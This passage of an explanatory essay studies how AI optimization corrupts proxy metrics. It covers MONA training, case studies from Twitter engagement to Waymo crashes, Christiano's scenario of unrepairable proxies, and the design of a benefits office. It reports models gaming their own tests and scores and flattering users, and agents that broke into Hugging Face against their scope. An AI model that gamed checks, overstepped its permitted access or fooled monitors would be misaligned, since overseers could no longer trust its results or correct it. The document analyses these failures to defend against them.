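Although the training is short-sighted, the overseer, who may be a person or a model of human judgment, considers whether the action is likely to be useful later. The model being trained can therefore still learn to follow a long plan if the overseer thinks each step makes sense.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a small Gemini model that had to write tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them. The first reward did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered, so the model could earn both rewards without solving the whole problem.

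Suppose a thorough set of tests and a very simple set each earn 0.9 points. The program that follows earns 0.5 with the thorough tests and 1.0 with the simple ones. Ordinary training rewards the totals, 1.4 and 1.9, so it pushes the model towards simple tests. MONA rewards the model's choice of tests only with the 0.9 that either set earns, so the model has no reason to prefer the simple ones, even if the overseer doesn't notice anything wrong with them.

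The experiment followed this pattern. Ordinary training produced simple tests, high scores and programs that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced lower scores but better programs. Both methods used the same feedback and gave consistent results across ten runs. The setup was artificial, with only two steps, and the researchers told the model to start as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

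MONA doesn't prevent faking that takes only one step. A model can still flatter a user in a single answer, so MONA would not have fixed the GPT-4o update. MONA also leaves the model with an incentive to make a bad plan sound good to the overseer.

Second, the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another test, the model had to summarize loan applications without letting applicants' nationality influence the decision. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the trained model learned to let nationality influence the result again. So the overseer can't use the easiest way to improve its approval, which is to try out each plan and reward whatever scores well.

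Third, MONA may rule out good ideas that people don't understand. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo probably wouldn't have learned that move under MONA, because no human overseer would have approved it beforehand. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning perfectly. But when the score is only a proxy, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may just exploit the score.

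In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary because the systems of the time could do only limited harm, and they recommended better monitoring instead. That reason is weaker now that agents work for hours and have broken into other organizations' systems. But training a leading model this way would still mean accepting lower scores than competitors get.

Developers also have to choose how much work counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues say it should be the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. If a person can reliably judge an hour of an agent's work, a 40-hour project needs about 40 approvals. With longer steps, the overseer would start approving work that only looks good.

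## What has happened to real metrics that AI already pushes on?

In a laboratory, researchers decide how hard a model optimizes a metric, and they usually hold back a trusted measure to check the result. A metric in everyday use rarely has such a check, and many people and systems may optimize it at once. Evidence from everyday use is messier, but it shows what happens when money and careers depend on the metric. This section examines six metrics that AI already affects, from engagement on Twitter, which had almost none of the five protective conditions, to cancer detection in a Swedish screening trial, which had nearly all of them.

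### Engagement on Twitter

Twitter's ranking algorithm decides which tweets each user sees first. The goal is to show people tweets they value, and the algorithm raises engagement as a proxy for that. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Few of the conditions that protected past metrics held for Twitter's algorithm. A reply takes seconds, and an infuriating tweet can get one as easily as a useful tweet can. Twitter both ran the algorithm and measured its success. The ten indicators were a weaker check than their number suggests, because a provocative tweet can raise most of them together. The algorithm also works at the speed of software. Platforms rarely ask users what they think of a post.

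For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users and collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

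Tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm were rated only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would beat a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the algorithm did 0.18 standard deviations worse than no ranking. The people who wrote the tweets it chose also seemed angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it raised the proxy with little improvement in the goal.

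Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each user rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, and they can leave out something society cares about.

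The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and their feeds came from a single moment. The audit shows that optimizing for engagement gained users very little compared with no ranking, but it can't show whether engagement was a better proxy in earlier years, when the algorithm was weaker.

### Job applications on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, workers compete for one-off jobs, such as designing a website, by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Employers want to hire someone who will do the job well, and how closely a proposal fitted the job description used to be a useful proxy for that.

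Three of the conditions were present before ChatGPT. A proposal tailored to the job was hard to fake because it took time to write. Employers were independent of the applicants, since they would bear the loss from a bad choice, and they used their own judgment when they read the proposals. A fourth condition was arguably present too, because workers could only write so fast. But overlapping indicators were weak. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that characteristics employers could see, such as a worker's reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

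The proxy worked because writing a good proposal was easier for able workers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a tailored proposal raises a worker's expected earnings by $5. If writing one takes $3 worth of an able worker's time and $8 worth of a less able worker's, only the able worker will write one. A language model cuts the time to almost nothing for both, so both send tailored proposals and the employer can no longer use them to tell which worker is more able.

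The data fit this account. Before language models, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Most of the jobs studied on the platform drew bids between $30 and $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

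To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing proposals and the cheaper workers could do the jobs at a lower cost. These results come from a model, and real employers may find a substitute for proposals, such as a short paid trial.

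In this case, the proxy stopped being informative because almost anyone could now score highly on it. Nothing lowered performance on the goal by directly rewarding bad work.

### Papers on arXiv

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The number of papers a researcher has written is a proxy for a contribution to knowledge, and universities and funders often reward it.

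The effort of writing a paper used to protect this proxy somewhat. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people could once produce independent papers only up to a practical limit, and arXiv's moderators restrained the few who went well above it. arXiv gains little from an author's long list of publications, so it is fairly independent. Other indicators, such as citations and reviews, arrive much later than the paper. Human judgment comes from volunteer moderators, whose time does not grow with the number of submissions.

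arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The number took about eight years to double and then doubled again in two. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. In the category for artificial intelligence, submissions grew more than sixfold in the same two years, as 闻乐 (2026) reports for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The moderators were seeing more papers with little content, and more "salami papers", in which authors slice one piece of research into several.

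arXiv has tried two repairs this year. In July it clarified that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, but only if there is incontrovertible evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier (2026) describes the rule). This catches careless authors, while a thin paper with correct references passes. Then, from October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, including any that it rejects. The cap applies to whoever submits the paper and ignores the other authors, so the astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns.

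Submissions rose despite the cap, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with about 3% in a typical month at the recent pace of growth. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed submissions. The cap was never likely to cut the total much, since few researchers submit more than 24 papers a year.

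The bigger uncertainty is whether the extra papers are bad. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post against the cap, argues that AI tools let people go from a question to a result in days, and that the pace of published science now depends on how much free time arXiv's volunteers have. Some of the growth surely is real research. Moderators' impressions suggest that quality has fallen, but the moderators give no rate, and a count of 40,000 papers doesn't measure their quality. Even if science has sped up, paper counts are now harder to interpret, because a researcher with ten papers may have done ten times the work or may have asked a model to divide one project into ten.

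### Streams on Deezer

The streaming service Deezer counts how often people play each song, and the count helps determine what musicians earn. The goal is to reward music that people want to hear. Streams are easy to fake, since a program can play songs all day with no one listening.

Deezer counts its own streams but has little reason to inflate the count. Services pay royalties from a limited pool, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, so fake plays mostly take money from other musicians. If every stream earned the same and 8% of streams were fake, fraudsters would collect 8% of the pool unless somebody removed those plays. Deezer has some overlapping checks, including a detector for AI-generated music and a way to identify fraudulent streams, and its editors still choose songs for some playlists. Fraudsters are fast because they can generate songs and plays automatically.

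Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and more than 50,000 by November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that by April 2026 these tracks made up over 44% of daily uploads but still only 1% to 3% of streams. The number of uploads would already be useless as a basis for paying artists.

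Deezer removed AI-generated songs from its playlists, partly to find out how many people chose them on their own, and about 70% of the few remaining streams were fraudulent (Michigan Public (2025)). Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* gives a later figure of up to 85% for 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue.

These percentages also show that most fake streams went to music that was not AI-generated. If AI-generated songs attract at most 3% of streams and 85% of those are fake, their fake streams make up at most about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the 8% that are fraudulent. If they attract only 1% of streams, that share falls to about a tenth. Streams were easy to fake before anyone could generate a song in seconds, and AI probably helps fraudsters mainly by supplying many songs to spread the plays across, so that no single song looks suspicious.

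Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, so the corrected count may still track listening fairly well. But the evidence for that comes from Deezer's own detectors, and any fraud they miss counts as real listening.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Breast cancer screening aims to find dangerous cancers early enough to treat them. A common proxy for this is sensitivity. In the Swedish trial, sensitivity was the number of cancers that screening found, divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared in the following two years.

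*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 105,934 women, randomly divided into two groups. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

The trial had almost every protection. A cancer that the system misses may still become obvious later. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities funded the trial. The researchers measured sensitivity, false alarms and "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings. Interval cancers can take two years to appear, so there was little opportunity to tune the system against them during the trial. At least one radiologist read every scan.

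Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the system did not simply flag more women. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, but that difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it had set out to do.

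Sensitivity alone would have made screening with AI look better than it was. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening with AI found 338 cancers, 76 more than without it, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93). If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been far larger. Chance may explain part of the gap, but many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later or never.

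Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm still raises sensitivity. If the ordinary group had found 65 additional cancers of this kind, its sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9% without anyone benefiting. There is some evidence against explaining the actual improvement this way, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they started, which are more likely to be harmless. Finding an invasive cancer three years early could also save a life. Interval cancers help distinguish harmless extra detections from useful ones, and later screening rounds will help more.

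The proxy therefore appears to have stayed reliable, at least for one AI system used by fairly experienced radiologists in one country. But the trial put little pressure on the proxy. If hospitals paid the supplier for every cancer the system found, the supplier would have a reason to make the system more sensitive to harmless cancers. Kristina Lång, who led the study, wants continuous monitoring wherever hospitals introduce such systems.

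### Waymo's injury crashes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its best-known safety metric is injury-causing crashes per million miles, a proxy for how safe its cars make the roads.

Serious crashes are hard to fake or hide because they involve other drivers, police and hospitals. The crash data is only partly independent of Waymo. Federal rules require the company to report crashes, but no rule requires it to report how far its cars drive, and it does the best-known analysis itself. Waymo also counts serious injuries and inflated airbags, so the indicators overlap well. Injury crashes happen about once per 1.5 million miles, which is too rare for quick trial and error. Federal investigators can examine individual crashes, but no one in the car can take over.

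Through June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million driverless miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 on the same streets, so its cars had 82% fewer. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%.

The human figure includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without that adjustment, the figure would be about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer crashes. Waymo also lists which federal crash reports it counted, so others can repeat the calculation.

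*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent analysis from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. The researchers read descriptions of the crashes that companies had reported from 2021 to 2024, judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared those with police records for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. In Austin their crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on very few miles.

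The two analyses agree closely on the reduction in injuries but disagree on the rates behind it. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, each roughly 40% of the corresponding rate in Waymo's analysis. They covered different years, left out very minor injuries and did not adjust for the streets where Waymo drives most. It is reassuring that the ratio stayed similar despite these differences, although other choices might have changed it.

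Both analyses depend on mileage that only Waymo can count. Waymo would have to have overstated that mileage more than fivefold for its cars to be no safer than people by its own figures. Depending on company mileage is a bigger problem for other companies. Cruise, a former rival, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered serious enough to report, but it published no comparable mileage, so nobody outside the company could calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal data aren't good enough for continuous monitoring as the fleets grow.

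A company could also lower its injuries per mile without making any trip safer by driving more empty miles, since an empty car has no passengers to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. More empty driving could even raise the total number of injuries by adding traffic. There is no evidence that Waymo adds empty miles to improve its injury rate. A car that blocked an ambulance without hitting anyone would not appear in the injury figures either.

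### Comparing the cases

The table shows the conditions during the period when AI affected each metric.

| Metric | Hard to fake | Independent measurer | Overlapping indicators | Slow optimizer | Human judgment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter engagement | No | No | Weak | No | Rarely | Little gain for users, and a loss on political tweets |
| Tailored job applications | No longer | Yes | Weak | No longer | Yes | Lost most of its information |
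| Number of papers | Less than before | Mostly | Yes, but late | No longer | Overloaded | Harder to interpret, effect on science unknown |
| Deezer streams | No | Partly | Partly | No | A little | Mostly fake for AI songs, corrected count uncertain |
| Cancers found by screening | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Appears to have held |
| Waymo injury crashes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Appears to have held |

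AI affected all six metrics, but the results differ widely, so AI's presence alone doesn't determine whether a proxy fails. The two metrics that appear to have remained reliable also had the most protection, which fits the claim that these protective conditions matter.

The most convincing support comes from Freelancer.com, because we can compare the same market before and after AI changed it. Employers remained independent and kept reading proposals, but with AI, tailoring was no longer hard to fake, and it soon stopped predicting good work. Independence and human judgment could not make up for the loss. AI did its damage by removing one of the protective conditions, so it makes little sense here to ask whether AI or the conditions decided the result.

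Light optimization pressure might also explain the two successes. As far as the evidence shows, neither the screening system nor the driving software was optimizing for the published number, whereas Twitter's algorithm optimized directly for engagement and the fraudsters on Deezer wanted only streams. The screening and crash figures might therefore have stayed reliable even with fewer protections.

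The optimizers also differ. On Freelancer.com and arXiv, thousands of people used AI to write faster, each for their own reasons. Those cases show what happens to a proxy that depended on effort when text becomes easy to produce, but they provide little evidence about an AI system that pursues a score by itself.

Selection bias is another problem, because researchers can compare a proxy with its goal only where somebody has measured both, and those places probably already have independent measurers and several indicators. Waymo looks good partly because it chose to publish its mileage, and a company with a worse record can choose not to publish. A hospital might never write up a screening system that disappointed it. The table's entries are also judgments made by people who already know how each case turned out.

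None of the six cases has both strong protection and an AI system that optimizes hard for the published number. Lean's proof checker comes closest, but hospitals and taxi companies have no measure that exact.

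## Can the conditions be rebuilt on purpose, and would anyone pay for it?

Researchers, regulators and companies have each rebuilt some of the five conditions, at least for a while. OWE-Bench's sealed grader made results harder to fake, Gujarat's new audit rules made the measurers independent, and OpenAI stopped an optimizer while its staff worked on the safeguards. It is harder to put all five into one ordinary service, pay for them every year, and keep them working as AI improves.

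Suppose a city's benefits office lets an AI system decide claims and scores it on how many it closes. The goal is to pay people who qualify the right amount promptly. The system learns that it can close a claim in seconds if a document is missing. The applicant often applies again, which creates a second claim to close. When the office notices, it stops counting these closures, but it will need more fixes after this one.

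### Why repair might stop working

Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while and then fail, in three stages. At first, people recognize each problem, improve the proxy and add restrictions. Then the system becomes too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it, so they have to rely on trial and error, which requires a score that will again be something easy to measure. Finally, large attempts at reform meet resistance from millions of optimizers whose simple goals the reform would set back.

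In the benefits office, the second stage might begin when managers buy another AI system to find faults in the first. They score it on how far complaints fall, which it could achieve by improving the decisions or by recommending a longer complaint form. By the third stage, other AI systems summarize the complaints, brief the managers and draft the budget. These systems can block a reform without any plan to do so, because each has learned to produce whatever keeps its own score high.

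Christiano gives two reasons why people might not step in. People really would be getting richer for a while, so informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down anyway would fall behind economically and militarily. In the second half of the post, on AI systems that seek influence, he adds that whoever suppresses a system's bad behavior must understand more than the system does. If people have to automate the suppression, the automated part faces the same pressures.

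The argument has three premises:

1. Repairing the proxies eventually becomes too hard for people.
2. AI systems that take over the repair will optimize an easily measured score, and will fake it too.
3. Once that has happened, resistance defeats any later attempt at reform.

Patching also supports the first premise, because it leaves behind the faults that staff can't recognize. Suppose there are 100 ways to fake the office's score, and staff would recognize 90 of them on sight. Once they have blocked those 90, they would miss any of the 10 that remain. The number of faults they find falls to zero, just as it would if the system had stopped faking the score.

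### Would people use AI to fix the problem?

Carl Shulman thought people would either use fairly well aligned AI to improve alignment and repair the damage, or lose nearly all control. He could also imagine AI systems taking over some countries while other countries kept control of their AI systems.

This objection applies mainly to the third premise. It gives good reason to doubt that society would stay half-broken for a long time, but it doesn't show which extreme is more likely. It also depends on whoever controls the AI wanting the damage undone. A company that earns money from clicks may have good tools for reducing manipulation but not want to use them.

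Christiano's answer in the same discussion was fairly optimistic about preventing crude faking. He thought an AI system learning to tamper with its sensors would probably make clumsy attempts first. A weaker AI could recognize these and give them a low reward, so the behavior would never develop. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. OpenAI's monitoring in September 2026 is a mixed example, since it caught one agent's forbidden internet access but had missed earlier attempts.

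In response to Shulman, a commenter called SoerenMind pointed out that only somewhat aligned AI systems may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to improve alignment. The plan works best if the systems produce solutions that people can check, but then supervising the systems would have been fairly easy from the start. Much of Shulman's optimism therefore depends on how well people can check the work.

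Two other commenters disputed the first premise. Rohin Shah pointed out that the story assumes human reasoning stays as strong as it is now, although people could use AI to improve it. The debate experiment gives this some support, since judges did much better after hearing two models argue. Donald Hobson argued that people would give power only to systems they had tested, and that public failures would slow deployment. If a system lengthened the forms for reporting crimes to reduce reported crime, people would soon notice. They would have to patch the system many times before it found a method they missed.

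Hobson found this reassuring, but an AI system can go through many rounds of patching quickly. The delay helps only if people use it both to block the latest trick and to get better at detecting faking.

### Does the story start at all?

Some objections dispute the earlier claim that optimizing measurable goals will do serious harm. One is historical. Around 1950 the mathematician George Dantzig, who had invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimization problems, used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. On this view, people try a new method on everything, find out where it fails and stop using it there, and they kept caring about love and justice even though computers couldn't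 calculate them.

The Dantzig precedent counts against the first premise only where errors are obvious and people can still reject the output. Dantzig could see at a glance that the vinegar was a mistake, and he was free to ignore the computer. A benefits system that makes its own decisions affects people before anyone reads its output, and its wrong refusals are hard to tell from its correct ones.

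Another objection, the lack of evidence, was reasonable in 2019 but is weaker now. It held that if proxies gradually diverged from goals as machine learning spread, there should have been signs by the end of the 2010s, when companies already used machine learning widely. But Twitter's ranking raised engagement while doing little for users, GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because of users' clicks, and agents have cheated on tests without being asked to. These cases show proxies failing, but they aren't evidence that repair fails, since OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days.

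Machine learning has other weaknesses that could also make progress lopsided, so one can ask why ease of measurement should matter more. For example, machine learning has done better with huge datasets than with small ones, and has been weak at working out causes. A possible answer is that these other weaknesses will probably shrink as AI improves, whereas a system that gets better at raising its score can get worse for the people it serves. But that answer assumes that training will keep relying on measurable scores, and future systems might instead be able to pursue a goal as people understand it. Christiano himself accepts that a preference for easy measurements is not a necessary feature of AI.

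### Is checking easier than doing?

The most promising reply to the second premise is that people can often check a solution they could not have found, with Lean's proof checker as the ideal case. If so, AI can search for solutions while people make the final judgment, and the chain of AI systems checking each other ends with a person.

Benefit claims are less clear-cut, but people wrote the rules for other people to apply. Suppose a trained caseworker can decide a claim from its documents in an hour and a half. Each year, the office could have caseworkers decide a random sample of 2,000 claims again and compare their decisions with the AI system's. If the system's true error rate is 5%, the sample estimate will usually be within one percentage point of it. A sample of 2,000 would be enough whether the office handled 200,000 claims a year or 200 million, so a growing volume of work doesn't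 by itself make human checking impractical.

Growing difficulty could be rebuilt on purpose. Wen's evaluators got worse at judging answers after training had made the answers more convincing, and a caseworker who reviews a benefits decision by reading the AI system's explanation may have the same trouble. It is safer for the caseworker to decide from the documents alone.

Checking a repair to a metric is also harder than deciding whether a claim is true. It is easy to confirm that a new rule blocks a known trick, but confirming that no other trick will work requires anticipating everything a later system might try. The reply therefore refutes the second premise for work with checkable results, but not for the design of the metric.

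That may be enough for this office, because a new trick that produces wrong decisions will still raise the error rate in the random sample, even if nobody can identify it. The regress stops at work that people can do themselves, but there may be no such stopping point for AI research or national economic policy.

### Who gains from a weak metric?

Resistance to repair can arise without advanced AI. Clarke named lobbying by the people who profit as one way the world might get stuck, and plenty of people connected to a benefits office might profit. The supplier earns more if its contract pays per closed case, and the managers and the mayor can report a shorter queue.

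Some invented figures illustrate how large the gains could be. The office decides 200,000 claims a year. Caseworkers used to cost $50 per decision, or $10 million a year, and the AI system costs $5, or $1 million a year. Under the weak metric, the AI system wrongly refuses 2% of all claims. Those 4,000 households each lose $3,000 a year, a total of $12 million, which the city keeps if it pays benefits from its own budget.

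Suppose good protections cost $1.1 million a year and prevented all of these errors. Claimants would gain more than ten times that amount, but the city would be about $13 million worse off. The claimants can't easily pool their money to buy better measurement, and many don't know they were wrongly refused. The city does lose money on each overpayment, so it has a good reason to pay for checks that catch overpayments and much less reason to look for wrongful refusals.

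The same imbalance exists at AI companies to some extent. Stricter tests delay a company and lower its scores, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders. But the company loses something from weak metrics too, because customers complain about coding agents that fake their tests and, unlike benefits claimants, can take their business elsewhere.

### Designing a metric that is harder to game

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes the choices designers can make and the trade-offs of each. A good metric should be cheap, available, quick, simple, fair, trustworthy and hard to corrupt, but these properties conflict. Manheim suggests putting more effort into a metric when it is more important and when people are more likely to manipulate it.

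Some of the advice is about preparation. Designers can "pre-game" a proposed metric by imagining how people would exploit it and closing the gaps they find. They should also set dates for reviewing it, because even a good metric tends to drift as behavior changes. Other advice is about the metric itself:

- **Limit the reward.** A bonus for reaching a fixed standard gives people less reason to cheat than a bonus that keeps growing. Some will still cheat to reach the standard.
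- **Measure more of the goal.** If reading and arithmetic make up a school's whole score, science and art count for nothing. Even a rough measure of art reduces the pressure to cut it. Adding more written exams doesn't help if students can cheat on all of them.
- **Keep the details secret.** People who understand the goal but not the exact measure have to guess, and the best guess is to do good work. Secrecy wears off as rewards reveal what counts, and it can seem unfair.
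- **Choose the measure afterwards.** This makes gaming risky, but it gives evaluators room for favoritism. Manheim suggests fixing a list of measures in advance and deciding later only which to drop or how to weight them.
- **Randomize.** Uncertain weights make gaming less rewarding, at some cost to fairness and motivation.
- **Stop measuring.** If the distortion does more harm than the incentive does good, the best metric is none.

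Manheim wrote mainly about human workers, and not all of this carries over to AI. Random weights may deter a teacher who receives one bonus a year. But suppose each AI decision earns a score that puts 80% of the weight on either speed or accuracy, chosen by a coin toss after the decision. Over a million decisions, the weights average out to half and half, and a system trained on the total learns to maximize that average. Secrecy has a similar problem, since training on a score gradually reveals it.

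Fairness, though, is less of an obstacle with AI systems than with people. A teacher can reasonably object to a secret test that decides their pay six months later. An AI system's motivation doesn't suffer if the office withholds an audit result and never explains it. The supplier may object, but it can price that risk into its contract.

### Simpler metrics and narrower systems

The economist Daron Acemoglu wants to reduce the need for such designs. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that the main problem is what he calls distorted intelligence. Companies use reinforcement learning to train models to raise imperfect metrics, such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores, and the models learn to cheat, flatter and sound too confident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of them noted that the attack was out of scope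 and reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Acemoglu suspects that the damage spreads because companies adjust the whole model for each new skill. Training for legal work, for instance, might unpredictably change how the model behaves elsewhere. He would prefer applications that use only some of a model's abilities in a clearly defined area, together with simpler metrics that are harder to game.

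The diagnosis fits the large differences in cheating between leading companies' models, which suggest that training matters a lot. The claim about spreading damage is more speculative, and Acemoglu says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

The two halves of the remedy are not equally strong. "Cases closed" is a very simple metric, and it is very easy to game. Manheim explains that combining several measures makes gaming harder, but also makes it harder for designers to see how someone might game them. A simple metric works well if it is already close to the goal, as child mortality is. Otherwise, simplifying the metric leaves more of the goal unmeasured.

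Limiting what the system can do is more useful, because it removes ways to fake good results. A benefits system that can read claims and recommend decisions, but can't edit records or write to applicants, has no way to discourage people from appealing. It could still recommend refusing difficult claims, so the office would also need the other protections.

In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) objects to such limits, which he describes as walls on use. He argues that they would block experiments and leave the remaining ones to a few people, and that most of today's everyday uses of AI would not exist under them. He would deal with problems after they appear, as societies do with flawed people. He admits to a bias, because strict rules would probably rule out a startup he favors.

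Correcting problems afterwards works when someone notices them and can still put them right. This is often the case with a chatbot that people use by choice, but less so with a benefits office, where a wrongly refused applicant may give up and never contact the office again. Limiting what the system can do also sacrifices less usefulness there, since a system that decides housing support doesn't need to browse the web. The disagreement between the two economists matters more for general-purpose assistants, where it is hard to predict which experiments will be useful.

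### What rules require outside evaluation?

Rules could make companies pay for measurement they would not otherwise buy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to using qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. There are exceptions, for example if a model is as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if the company searched for evaluators and found none.

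California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, required less. Large developers of the most advanced models had to publish a safety framework and disclose, for each new model, how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by disclosing that none were. Both sets of rules let the developer pick the evaluator instead of having one assigned at random, as in Gujarat.

Company policy went further in some respects in 2026. OpenAI wants developers to build towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that arguing with the same rigor is harder for AI, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. In November, it described its safeguards for three stages: research,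 use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

A safety case requires the developer to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, so a critic can attack a particular step. But it can also become a proxy if managers reward teams for getting documents approved, because the teams will learn what reviewers approve.

Outsiders can now examine some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosure, cool-off periods, dispute resolution and publication terms. Four assessors are better than one, especially if they use different methods. But the company set up this pilot itself, and it could lapse when money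 gets tight or a report is embarrassing.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to set common rules on transparency, to build public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments, and to shift companies' incentives. The request makes sense because a rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, though OpenAI has an interest in what the rules say.

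More evaluation helps only if the results are informative. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) criticizes oversight built on benchmarks because models "perform for the test", and proposes governing through inquiry instead. A law that required every developer to pass a fixed benchmark would give them another target to optimize for.

These rules and policies are about large risks from the most advanced models. They would not cover how a city should score its benefits system, so the city would have to design the scoring itself.

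### A design for the benefits office

Before launch, the office should limit the system to reading applications and recommending decisions. Separate software should send the letters and keep a log the system can't change. The supplier should earn its full fee if 95% of applicants get a decision within 20 days, and nothing extra for going faster. A small team should also spend a few weeks trying to get a high score without helping anyone, as OWE-Bench's designers did with their tests.

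The table lists one protection for each condition. The costs are rough guesses for an office that receives 200,000 claims a year and refuses 40,000 of them.

| Condition | Protection | Yearly cost | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to fake | A case counts as closed only after 90 days without an appeal or a new application | $100,000 | People who give up count as successes |
| Independent measurer | A national audit office decides 2,000 random claims again | $180,000 | The log omits some claims, or the audit loses its funding |
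| Overlapping indicators | Interviewers phone 1,500 applicants, including some the office refused | $60,000 | The people in most trouble don't answer |
| Slow optimizer | The supplier updates the system four times a year, after a trial on 2% of claims | $150,000 | Urgent exceptions become routine |
| Human judgment | A caseworker spends 20 minutes on every proposed refusal and can overrule it | $600,000 | Caseworkers start approving everything |

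The protections cost about $1.1 million in total, or $5.45 per claim, which is slightly more than the AI system. The two together still cost only $2.1 million, compared with $10 million for the old office. Human review makes up more than half the cost of the protections, so managers will be most tempted to cut it.

Caseworkers should read the documents and reach a view before they see the system's recommendation. The office can test whether they still read carefully by mixing in old refusals that a tribunal overturned and counting how many they catch. If the share falls from 80% to 30%, the review has become a formality. Real past errors work better for this than invented ones, which may be easier to spot than the mistakes the system learns in training.

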